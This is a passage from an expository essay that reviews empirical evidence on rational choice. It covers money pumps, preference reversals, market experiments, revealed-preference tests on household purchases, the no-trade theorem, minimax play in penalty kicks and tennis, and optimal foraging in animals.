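She now has the mug she started with and $3 less. After 100 rounds she will have lost $300. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) say this should be possible with anyone who systematically violates transitivity and will pay a little for each improvement.

The pump fails if she looks ahead. Suppose she knows that the trader will make these three offers in order and leave as soon as she refuses one. If she accepted the second offer, she would also accept the third, and would end up trading the green mug for the red one and being $2 poorer. She prefers green to red, so she will refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore worth accepting, and she goes home with the green mug for $1. The trader can't exploit her preferences even though they are still circular.

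Competition between traders can also protect her. If one trader charges $1 a swap, a rival can charge 50 cents, and the fee may fall to zero. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) proves a similar result for people whose preferences change over time. In a competitive market without transaction costs, no series of trades can leave anyone strictly worse off, except in special cases. With transaction costs, such losses become plausible, but only for people who misjudge their own future behavior. A later version of the paper (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) concludes that competitive markets protect consumers from many forms of exploitation, so competition can remove the losses that were supposed to teach people to be coherent.

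### Preference reversals and forced losses

Experimenters can impose the penalty themselves. They usually impose it on preference reversals, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. In a typical pair of gambles, the "P bet" wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1. The "$ bet" wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. Many people choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet.

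Real stakes do not eliminate preference reversals. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews an experiment by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who had set out to discredit the finding. Of the subjects who chose the P bet, 56% of those on a fixed payment priced the $ bet higher, compared with 70% of those who played for money. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

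Suppose someone prices the $ bet at $5 and the P bet at $3, but would rather have the P bet. A trader can sell her the $ bet for $5, exchange it for the P bet, and buy the P bet back for $3. She ends up with no bet and $2 less. *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) put participants through such losing cycles whenever their choices and prices conflicted. According to *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007), participants who repeated the same task quickly stopped giving answers that the experimenters could exploit, and they also avoided losses on new pairs of bets.

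Later experimenters found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, and that explaining money pumps with made-up examples worked even when people lost no real money. People mainly lowered their price for the $ bet, but they also lowered their prices for other long shots that had not cost them money. This is good evidence that people can learn to avoid a money pump, but they may only have become warier of long shots.

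Loomes and colleagues doubt that it explains much about ordinary markets. Outside the laboratory, people meet open money pumps mainly in confidence tricks, and they protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers from strangers. These rules work just as well for people with cyclic preferences.

### Repeated markets without a money pump

In an ordinary market, people lose money from only some of their mistakes. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to a student, but he bids £5 for it in an auction where every successful bidder pays the same market price. If that price is £4, he pays £1 more than the bet is worth to him and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £6, he doesn't buy, and if it is £2, he gets a bargain, so he doesn't learn in either case that his bid was too high.

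Loomes and colleagues tested how much people learn from trading in this kind of market. They had 175 students, in groups of five or seven, buy and sell two bets in auctions of six rounds each. The $ bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the P bet an 81% chance of £4. At the end, each student chose between the two bets, and the researchers compared this choice with the student's prices in the first and last rounds.

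| Prices used | Chose the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet, priced the P bet higher | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 | 53 |

Six rounds of auctions did not reduce the number of students who contradicted themselves, but they did reduce another anomaly, the tendency to ask more for a bet than one would pay for it. By the last round, the gap between market selling and buying prices was no longer statistically significant, though individual students still asked more than they bid. In the selling auctions, the market price of the $ bet fell from 1.62 to 1.27 times that of the P bet, the same ratio as in the buying auctions from the start. The students seem to have learned not to overprice what they were selling without learning anything about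 the conflict between their prices and their choices.

Some apparent learning is also imitation. In an earlier study, *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1993) found that reversals became less frequent and less lopsided over repeated auctions. But their second-price selling auctions set the market price from the low end of what sellers asked, and subjects' asking prices followed the market prices they had just seen. Someone who copies a low market price will ask less for the $ bet, and so appear more consistent, without correcting any mistake. Loomes and colleagues avoided this bias by setting the price at the median.

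Experience with the gambles may help more than experience with trading. Kim and Hoffman (2018), in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let some of their 77 subjects watch each bet played ten times before they chose or named a price. Among subjects who chose the P bet and priced the two bets differently, 27% of those who had watched priced the $ bet higher, compared with 56% of those who had not. The comparison includes only 42 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. None of them had lost any money, which suggests that some reversals come from a poor sense of the odds that a demonstration can correct.

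### Experienced traders

The gap between selling and buying prices is one form of the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. In 2003 the economist John List published the best-known evidence that market experience removes this effect. List gave 148 people at a sports-card show one of two pieces of memorabilia, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. Since chance decided who got which, about half of them should have wanted to swap, whatever their tastes. About 45% of the professional dealers swapped, but fewer than a quarter of the non-dealers did. Non-dealers who made six or more trades a month, typically over several years, also showed no significant reluctance to swap.

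The comparison alone can't show that trading changed anyone. People who hate parting with their possessions are unlikely to become dealers, so the experienced traders may have been different from the beginning. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, addressed this problem by controlling their subjects' trading experience. They suspected that people are more unsure about the act of trading than about which good they like, so they made some subjects trade away what they owned in a series of exchanges. In a later test, these subjects no longer avoided trading.

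This supports List's view that experience can remove the effect, and helps explain why so much experience was necessary at the card show. People who are afraid to trade avoid trading, so they never learn that it is harmless. The experimenters forced participants to trade, which markets rarely do.

Expertise in a market doesn't remove every anomaly there, either. In 2002, List found that professional card dealers sometimes valued a bundle of cards less than a smaller bundle contained in it, which violates dominance.

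### Consistency and household wealth

If inconsistent choices lose people money, people who choose more consistently should end up richer. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested this with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each made 25 choices, dividing a budget between two accounts whose prices varied. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability and paid out only the points in it. The average score on the CCEI, the 0-to-1 consistency index, was 0.881. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version with 50 choices.

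Choi and colleagues then looked at the wealth of 517 households in which the person who managed the finances had taken part. Households where that person scored one standard deviation higher had 18% more wealth, after adjustment for income, education, occupation and family structure. Other versions of the analysis gave 15% to 19%. The p-value of 0.017 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 33%, so the link is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers also adjusted for the household's income from two and four years earlier.

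They interpret the score as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions. That is plausible, but the study measured consistency and wealth at about the same time and manipulated neither. Careful people may both save more and pay closer attention to an online experiment, in which case their consistency did not make them rich. The data also don't suggest that people become more consistent over a lifetime of buying and saving. Older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, a bigger difference than the one between low and high incomes. Cognitive decline or unfamiliarity with computers could explain this difference and hide some benefit of experience.

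### The cost of inconsistent shopping

Supermarket records show people making familiar choices with their own money. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, examined two years of food purchases by 494 households at four stores in a Midwestern American city. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and tested whether they satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference, the condition in Afriat's theorem.

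For each violation, they calculated how much an imaginary trader could have earned by buying each bundle when it was cheaper and reselling it to the household at the prices the household paid. For the shopper in the earlier two-day example, the trader's profit would be the 35% she could have saved by swapping the days on which she bought the two bundles.

Of the 494 households, 396 violated the axiom at least once. A typical violation cost about 6% of the spending involved, or $12.80 on an average month's spending of $213. Households did not lose this sum every month, and half of them had at most two inconsistent pairs of periods out of a possible 325.

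Even these figures may exaggerate the inconsistency. The researchers knew the shelf prices but not all the coupons that shoppers could have used, and price errors as large as those discounts could explain every violation they found. But the data were also a poor test of deliberate choice, because when the researchers simulated households that divided their food budgets at random, only three or four in 494 violated the axiom, far fewer than among the real households.

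The trader can also profit from a buyer who is rational. Suppose a man buys 10 apples at $1 each and, after a pay rise, 20 apples at $2 each. A trader who bought the 20 apples at $1 and the 10 at $2 would spend $40 and collect $50 from him. But the man's choices are consistent, since he bought more apples because he was richer. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) therefore separates two notions of the money pump, which correspond to two notions of utility maximization. Echenique and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the profit only where a household has violated the axiom.

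Nobody collected the 6%, so the families had no reason to notice their inconsistency. A real trader would have needed to know each family's future purchases and be able to resell groceries at the right moment. With 26 periods there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles, though a trader would need to find only one profitable cycle. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, showed that even computing a household's average money-pump cost is impractical in large datasets. Here, too, older households had more severe violations.

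### Avoiding losses without a utility function

People learn best from losses when the same choice comes up often, trying something different is easy, and the loss follows quickly and obviously from the mistake. Chu and Chu's participants lost money within minutes of contradicting themselves and could answer differently in the next round. A couple may choose a mortgage only twice in their lives, and by the time they can judge the result, it also reflects interest rates, house prices and luck. A household that makes a poor choice also usually stays in the market, with less to spend.

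Where the pressure works, it removes the loss, which can happen in many ways. The woman with the mugs could refuse to take back any mug she has given up. That rule caps her losses at $2, but she still prefers red to blue, blue to green and green to red, so no utility function describes her preferences.

A person can be fully consistent and still choose badly. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, someone who put every point in the same account each time would have a perfect CCEI of 1, since the choices fit a utility function that counts only that account. But both accounts were equally likely to pay, so this person would violate dominance whenever the chosen account was more expensive. Of the 1,182 participants, 29 chose almost exactly this way or always picked the same end of the budget line.

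Maximizing expected utility is an even stricter standard. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, reanalyzed this experiment and two others, each with more than 1,000 subjects, and measured how far each person's choices were from maximizing expected utility. Some people with high CCEI scores came close, while others were far from it.

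## Do markets and players reach the equilibria that theorems describe?

A theory can be wrong about every trader in a market and still predict the price, because the price depends on all of them together. Economists make these predictions using equilibria, which are situations in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. A competitive equilibrium is a price at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers want to sell, when everyone takes the price as given. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Theorems prove that both exist under broad conditions, but not that real traders or players will reach them.

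### Vernon Smith's auctions

Textbook accounts of competitive equilibrium usually assume so many traders that none of them can affect the price. They often add an imaginary auctioneer, who calls out prices until supply equals demand and only then allows trade. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, tested whether trading would reach the competitive equilibrium without either. Each student playing a buyer had a card showing the most he could pay for one unit of a fictitious good, and each seller's card showed the least she could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers called out prices and anyone could accept an offer from the other side. Each trading period lasted five to ten minutes, and the next began with the same cards.

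In the first of ten experiments, the buyers' limits ran from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and the sellers had the same limits. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade, so the theory predicts six trades at that price. The limits would also allow all eleven pairs to trade at no profit, if the $3.25 buyer dealt with the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer with the $3.00 seller, and so on. The equilibrium trades produce a total profit of $7.50, the most that these traders could make.

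| Period | Trades | Average price | Typical distance of prices from $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | $0.24 |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | $0.16 |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | $0.10 |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | $0.11 |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | $0.07 |

Prices moved strongly towards the prediction in eight of the ten experiments. In one of them, the predicted price was $10.75, although every seller would have accepted $4.00. The average price rose from $5.29 in the first period to $10.90 in the fourth. The traders were students who earned no money for trading well. Sunder (2023) writes in *The importance of structural rationality* that thousands of later experiments have made the result well established.

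In one of the two exceptions, every seller had the same limit of $3.10, so none would make a profit at the predicted price, and prices settled about 20 cents above it. When Smith repeated the design with real payments, every trade in the third period took place at $3.10. In the other exception, only sellers could call out prices, as in an ordinary shop. Some buyers overpaid in the first period and then refused high offers. The average price fell to $2.12, below the predicted $2.25, and did not begin to recover until Smith let buyers make bids as well.

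Later experimenters looked for other conditions that would prevent convergence. In *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, prices still converged when traders were told everyone's values and costs, but giving some traders market power consistently moved prices away from the equilibrium. Markets in these experiments did not need many traders or an auctioneer to reach equilibrium, but the rules about who may name a price, which the simple theory ignores, made a difference.

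### Traders that bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders like Smith's students with programs that could not reason or learn. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Twelve programs traded in a double auction, each naming random whole-number prices between 1 and 200. In one version, a program could not bid more than a unit was worth to it or ask less than the unit cost. In the other, it could name any price in that range.

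Allocative efficiency is traders' total profit as a share of the maximum possible. It was close to 99% with the constrained programs, about the same as with human traders, and about 90% with the unconstrained programs. Sunder recalls that the two researchers spent months searching their software for an error that would explain the result.

Smith's first experiment shows why random bidding works so well. Suppose each buyer had picked a bid at random between zero and his limit. The $3.25 buyer would bid more than $2.00 about 38% of the time, the $2.25 buyer only 11% of the time, and the $1.75 buyer never. Sellers with low costs have the same advantage. The traders who should trade in equilibrium therefore tend to trade with each other, although nobody is trying to maximize anything. Gode and Sunder also analyzed a simplified market in which one seller and one buyer should trade and any number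 of others should not. They calculated that expected efficiency never falls below about 80%.

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Gode and Sunder had called their rule against trading at a loss a budget constraint that the market imposes, but no market organizer knows what a good is worth to each buyer or can stop her from bringing more money than it is worth to her. Refusing to trade at a loss is therefore the trader's own behavior, and the unconstrained programs, which lacked this minimal rationality, were less efficient.

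Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the programs' prices converged. Within a trading period, the standard deviation of prices was typically 8.53 for the constrained programs and 1.70 for experienced human traders. It was 1.74 for a program that used past bids and offers to estimate how likely others were to accept each price, then chose the most profitable one. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that the original result also depends on a less obvious assumption, that programs can draw fresh random prices. Without it, refusing losses is no longer enough for efficiency, and learning helps a great deal.

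Gode and Sunder's result holds in a weaker form. A double auction can allocate goods to the buyers who value them most even when traders have very little skill, but a stable price near the equilibrium seems to require some learning. Neither outcome requires traders to maximize expected utility or know what an equilibrium is, so the success of the competitive prediction is poor evidence for the theory of individual choice behind it.

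Whether a market reaches equilibrium also depends on the good being traded. Smith's buyers could not resell what they bought, but Ladley describes experiments in which people traded an asset that paid a dividend each period. Its true value fell steadily as fewer dividends remained. Everyone could calculate this value from the rules, yet prices often rose well above it and later crashed below it.

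### Individual choice and market demand

Even if every consumer maximized utility, economists could conclude little about the market as a whole. Suppose Ann and Ben each have $8 a day for coffee and tea.

| | Coffee price | Tea price | Ann buys | Ben buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 coffee, 0 tea | 2.5 coffee, 3 tea | 6.5 coffee, 3 tea |
| Day 2 | $1 | $2 | 3 coffee, 2.5 tea | 0 coffee, 4 tea | 3 coffee, 6.5 tea |

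Ann's choices are consistent. On day 2 she could have afforded her day 1 purchases, but on day 1 her day 2 purchases would have cost $8.50, more than she spent that day. Ben's choices are consistent too. But together they spent $16 each day, when the other day's combined purchases would have cost only $12.50. No single utility function fits their combined purchases, which have a CCEI of only 0.78.

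Between 1972 and 1974, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how far this problem extends. The excess demand for a good, zᵢ(p), is the amount that people want at prices p minus the amount they already own. If everyone maximizes a well-behaved utility function, total excess demand varies continuously with prices and stays the same if all prices double. It also satisfies

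Σ pᵢzᵢ(p) = 0

because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. Almost nothing else follows. Take any function with these three properties, and any range of prices that stays clear of zero. Debreu's version of the theorem guarantees an economy, with as many utility-maximizing consumers as goods, whose total excess demand is exactly that function throughout the range.

Individual optimization cannot guarantee that an economy has only one equilibrium or that prices will move towards it. In 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed an economy with three goods in which prices would circle forever if an auctioneer raised the price of whatever was scarce. In *Global Instability in Experimental General Equilibrium* (2004), Anderson, Plott and colleagues had people trade in versions of this economy through double auctions. Prices converged or moved in loops depending on who owned what at the start,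 as the model of price adjustment predicted.

The theorem allows the theorist to pick whatever tastes and possessions will produce the strange behavior, so it does not imply that real markets are chaotic. Real demand usually falls when the price rises, but optimization isn't needed to explain that. As Sunder and Ladley both recount, Gary Becker showed in 1962 that people who choose at random from what they can afford also buy less of a good when its price goes up. With two goods, someone who picks a random point on her budget line spends on average half her income on each, so doubling the price of one good halves the average amount she buys of it.

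### The no-trade theorem

For assets, one theorem makes a much more definite prediction, which is that a large class of trades should never happen. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, considered traders who dislike risk and who have already made every exchange that benefits all of them. Each then receives some private information. If they started with the same beliefs, and it is common knowledge among them that each is willing to trade, they can never agree to any trade at all. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

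Suppose a share's value is the average of two numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The owner knows one number and a possible buyer knows the other. They can trade at $50 if both agree.

An owner whose number is 40 might at first want to sell, because the other number is 50 on average and the share then seems to be worth $45. But suppose the buyer accepts only with a number above 50. Those numbers average 75, so when a sale goes through, the share is worth $57.50 on average and she loses by selling. She should sell only if her number is below 25. A buyer who realizes this expects a seller's number to average 12.5, so he should buy only if his own is above 87.5. The owner should then sell only below 6.25, and the buyer should buy only above 96.875. If they continue this reasoning, they end up not trading at all.

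The Bank for International Settlements counted $9.6 trillion a day in currency trading in April 2025, so four days of turnover exceeded the value of a year's world trade in goods and services. This volume doesn't refute the theorem, since firms also trade to insure themselves or raise cash, and dealers pass on much of what they buy. The low returns of private investors who trade often are harder to explain this way. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 households with accounts at an American discount broker. Those that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%.

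In *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008) ran an experiment with no possible gains from trade. They gave subjects private clues about an asset's value and let them set prices at which they would buy or sell. The subjects traded anyway, but they came closer to the no-trade equilibrium as they saw the results of their trades, rather than by reasoning it out.

Magnani (2023) lists three leading explanations in *Why do people violate no-trade theorems?* People may ignore what another person's willingness to trade reveals, as the owner with the number 40 did at first. They may also think they are better informed than others, or give too much weight to their own information. In a newer experiment that replaces this work, Magnani and Oprea found that overconfidence did not drive trade in their setting. The theorem's premises about beliefs are therefore false for many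 people, at least until they have practiced.

### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

Professional athletes have had plenty of practice, and some of their contests are close to games that mathematicians can solve. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player has a way of mixing his choices that guarantees him a certain average result, and his opponent has a mixture that prevents him from doing better. These mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. Two testable predictions follow. All the choices a player uses should succeed equally often, because otherwise he would switch to a more successful one. And when players repeat the game, their choices should follow no pattern that an opponent could exploit.

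In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tested both predictions on 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football. A kicker's natural side is the one across his body, which for a right-footed player is his left. The table gives the share of kicks that produced a goal.

| | Goalkeeper goes to the kicker's natural side | Goalkeeper goes to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the natural side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
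| Kick to the other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

Let q be the share of the time that the goalkeeper goes to the natural side. The kicker does equally well on both sides if

69.9q + 92.9(1 − q) = 95.0q + 58.3(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.58. If q were higher, kickers would score more often on the other side. A similar equation for the goalkeeper gives the kicker's mixture.

| Share choosing the natural side | Predicted | Observed |
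|---|---|---|
| Kickers | 61.5% | 60.0% |
| Goalkeepers | 58.0% | 57.7% |

These averages combine many players, so deviations in opposite directions could cancel out. Palacios-Huerta therefore also examined individual players who had taken part in many penalties. Their success rates did not differ significantly between sides, and their choices followed no detectable pattern.

Tennis gives a similar result for success rates. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Walker and Wooders (2001) recorded serves to the receiver's left and right in ten matches between top male professionals. They divided the serves into 40 groups by server and the side of the court he served from. The share of points the server won differed significantly between left and right in only one group, while about two would be expected to differ by chance if the true rates were equal. But the players switched direction too often,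 a common mistake when people try to be random.

Small samples made the first of these tests easy to pass. If a player serves 40 times to each side and wins 65% of those points, chance alone will typically separate the two success rates by about 10 percentage points, which could hide a real difference of the same size. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) avoided this problem by using nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. Men's success rates were very close to the prediction, and women's were somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players followed the theory more closely.

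It is unclear whether athletes who play close to minimax in their sport also do so in other games. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, reported that professional footballers did so in a laboratory card game. Levitt, List and Reiley (2010), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, found no such transfer among footballers, poker players or bridge players. If they are right, the athletes have learned to play one game well rather than to find equilibria in general.

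### First attempts at unfamiliar games

Most people meet a new game without such training. In the following example from Fudenberg and colleagues, each player picks one of three actions without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Column picks 1 | Column picks 2 | Column picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row picks 1 | 40, 40 | 10, 20 | 70, 30 |
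| Row picks 2 | 20, 10 | 80, 80 | 0, 100 |
| Row picks 3 | 30, 70 | 100, 0 | 60, 60 |

Action 3 pays more than action 2 whatever the opponent does, so a rational player never picks 2. Once both players have ruled out action 2, action 1 always pays more than action 3. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to pick 1 and earn 40 each, half of what they would earn if both picked 2. A player who expects her opponent to choose at random will pick action 3 instead, because it has the highest average payoff.

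Models of first-time play assume many people stop after a step or two of such reasoning. In the cognitive hierarchy model, the simplest players choose at random, the next level responds as well as possible to random play, and each higher level responds to a mixture of the levels below it. Fudenberg and colleagues tested this model on three overlapping sets of games, using data on 23,137 choices in 486 games with three actions per player. They measured error as the share of choices the model failed to predict, then calculated the model's predictive completeness, which is the share of the possible reduction in error that the model achieved.

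| Set of games | Random guessing | Cognitive hierarchy | Lowest achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action is always worse than another | 66% | 49% | 41% | 68% |
| Some outcome pays the two players much more in total than the model's choices do | 66% | 44% | 34% | 68% |
| One action is clearly the best response to random play | 66% | 28% | 27% | 97% |

The model's predictions are almost perfect where one step of reasoning points clearly to a single action. In the other two sets, people's choices also follow patterns that the model leaves out.

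Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, looked for such regularities in a much larger collection. They recruited 4,900 people online and collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Participants received no feedback between games, so they had little chance to learn. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted new ones better than the leading theories. The researchers used the network as the benchmark for completeness, with random guessing as zero.

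| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| One step of reasoning, with random errors and a dislike of risk | 82% |
| Two steps, with error rates that depend on the game | 96% |
| The number of steps also depends on the game | 97% |

Nash equilibrium probably scored low partly because it doesn't allow for random error, which also hurt prospect theory in the prediction competition. But the models that scored 96% and 97% use a neural network to set some of their parameters for each game, and their improvement over the 82% model shows that people's errors are systematic. Zhu and colleagues found that players respond less reliably to their own interests in some games than in others.

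They then built an index of a game's complexity from features such as the number of reasoning steps the equilibrium requires, how hard it is to compare the two actions, and how unequal the payoffs are. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over games that scored higher on the index and were less sure that they had chosen well, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). The index can be calculated from the payoffs alone, so it gives some indication, before anyone plays, of which games people are least likely to find their best response in.

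## Do animals forage as the optimal models predict?

Natural selection can fit an animal to a problem over many generations without reasoning, whereas people who meet a new game have to reason or guess. If birds that feed wastefully raise fewer chicks, the birds alive today should feed efficiently, much as Friedman expected competition to leave only firms close to maximum profit. In 1966 the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka turned this argument into mathematical predictions about what animals eat, and their approach grew into optimal foraging theory.

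Feeding habits matter to evolution because they affect offspring, but this effect is very hard to measure. The models therefore assume that animals maximize a stand-in, called a currency, which is usually the long-term average rate of energy intake. Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, considers this reasonable for an animal that drinks nectar and does little else while feeding, but much less reasonable for one whose food contains toxins or whose feeding grounds contain predators. Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov (1977), in *Optimal foraging*, concluded that the data available at the time supported the simple models reasonably well, though they expected the models to need much modification.

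### The prey model

The prey model covers an animal that meets food items one at a time and must decide whether to eat each one. Suppose a large worm gives a bird 8 units of energy and takes 4 seconds to eat, while a small worm gives 3 units and takes 3 seconds. An item's profitability is its energy divided by the time it takes to eat, which is 2 for the large worm and 1 for the small one. The bird should eat every large worm it meets. Whether it should eat a small one depends on how much energy it could gain by spending those 3 seconds looking for large ones.

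| Average search for a large worm | Intake from large worms alone, per second | Best response to a small worm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8 / (10 + 4) = 0.57 | Eat it |
| 4 seconds | 8 / (4 + 4) = 1.00 | Either |
| 2 seconds | 8 / (2 + 4) = 1.33 | Ignore it |

In general, let e₁ and e₂ be the energy in the better and the worse food, h₁ and h₂ the times needed to eat them, and λ₁ the number of better items the animal meets per second of searching. It should add the worse food to its diet if

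e₂/h₂ > λ₁e₁ / (1 + λ₁h₁)

The right-hand side is the animal's rate of energy gain from eating only the better food. Time spent on the worse food yields energy at the rate e₂/h₂, so eating it raises the animal's average rate only if e₂/h₂ is greater than the right-hand side.

The rule does not depend on how many small worms there are, so a bird that finds a large worm every 2 seconds should ignore small ones even if they cover the ground. As large worms become more common, the bird should switch from eating every small worm it finds to eating none as soon as the average search for a large one falls below 4 seconds.

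### Great tits, crabs and wasps

Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, tested the model on five captive birds. A moving belt carried two kinds of prey past them, both made from mealworms. When both kinds were scarce, the birds took both. When the more profitable kind came more often, they passed over the other kind, however frequently it appeared. This second result is a success for the model, because one might have expected the birds to eat more of whatever was common. But the birds changed their behavior gradually, whereas the model predicted an abrupt switch. Krebs and colleagues suggested that birds spend some time sampling both kinds to find out what is available.

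Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, presented birds with two types of prey in random order, so that they could not anticipate the next item. The model predicts that birds will eat both types when the more profitable one is scarce, and only the more profitable one when it is more common than a critical level. The birds ate the more profitable prey in 95% of cases. Below the critical level, their treatment of the less profitable prey was statistically indistinguishable from always eating it in 77% of cases. Above that level, they departed from always eating it in 67% of cases, but they never gave it up completely.

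Stephens (1990) reports in *Foraging Theory* that experimenters have consistently rejected the all-or-nothing prediction. The prediction also disappears in theory once the model allows an animal's choices to vary at all. In *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, Getty and Krebs built a model in which camouflaged prey are hard to tell from their background. It predicts that a bird will attack some items of a given kind and leave others. The great tits they tested changed their attack rates in the predicted direction when the mix of prey changed, but with a delay. The birds' choices suited the average conditions of the past several hours, including part of the previous day.

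Other animals came closer to the exact prediction. Crows on the shore often dig up small clams and leave them unopened. UC Santa Cruz's *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses* recounts a calculation of whether each clam was worth the time to open. The predicted percentages eaten at each size were very close to the crows' actual choices. *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour* describes a similar result for shore crabs, which chose mussels near the most profitable size when the supply was unlimited. When mussels of that size began to run out, the crabs took less profitable ones, both smaller and larger.

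In a 2001 review, Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen found that the prey model predicts diets less well when the prey can move than when it can't, as with clams and mussels. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence* summarizes their two explanations. The first is that researchers often start timing only after the capture, so they leave out the chase and overestimate how profitable mobile prey are. The second is that the diet of a predator that hunts mobile prey depends more on which prey it catches than on which it prefers. For example, a fox that eats mostly slow rabbits may have chased fast ones too.

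If this is right, the model should do better with prey that could flee but don't. Cicadas rely on camouflage, and the wasps that hunt them are much better fliers. *Near-Optimal Foraging in the Pacific Cicada Killer* reports that in one species small wasps took small cicadas, and large wasps took a larger share of large ones than chance would explain. A related wasp species in Arizona never took two much smaller kinds of cicada, but this is weak evidence of choice, because few of those cicadas were still alive when the wasps were hunting.

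### The marginal value theorem

Much food comes in patches, such as a flower, a bush or a pine cone, and an animal gets less from a patch the longer it stays. In the 1970s the biologist Eric Charnov worked out when it should leave. Let T be the travel time between patches and e(t) the energy the animal gains by staying in one for a time t. If the patches are alike, its average intake rate is

R(t) = e(t) / (T + t)

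Setting the derivative of R to zero gives the condition for the best stay:

e′(t) = e(t) / (T + t)

According to the marginal value theorem, an animal that maximizes its rate of energy intake should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to its average for the whole habitat, including travel time. The same condition applies when patches differ, so the animal should leave rich and poor patches at the same rate of gain.

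If the gain is the square root of the time spent, e(t) = √t, the condition becomes 1/(2√t) = √t/(T + t), which simplifies to t = T. The best stay therefore equals the travel time. After a 4-minute journey, the animal should stay 4 minutes, and the table shows what it loses by leaving earlier or later.

| Minutes in the patch | Energy gained | Intake per minute, travel included | Loss compared with the best stay |
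|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 20% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.250 | – |
| 7 | 2.65 | 0.241 | 4% |
| 9 | 3.00 | 0.231 | 8% |

An animal that stays more than twice as long as it should loses only 8% of its intake. Selection against overstaying is therefore weak, and a small advantage of staying put, such as safety, could outweigh the loss. An animal loses five times as much by leaving 3 minutes early as by leaving 3 minutes late, so one that is unsure of the best moment does better to aim a little late.

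### Animals that stay too long

The theorem implies that animals should stay longer in each patch when patches are farther apart. Richard Cowie confirmed this in 1977 with great tits searching for food in artificial patches in an aviary. In 1990, Stephens knew of only two studies that contradicted the prediction, and thought it might be the most general empirical trend to come out of two decades of optimality modeling in behavioral and evolutionary ecology.

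Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, surveyed studies that compared the time animals spent in a food patch to the theorem's exact prediction. In 26 of them, the direction of any error was clear.

| Typical result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Animals stayed too long | 19 |
| Animals left too early | 2 |
| Both errors about equally common | 2 |
| Stays matched the prediction | 3 |

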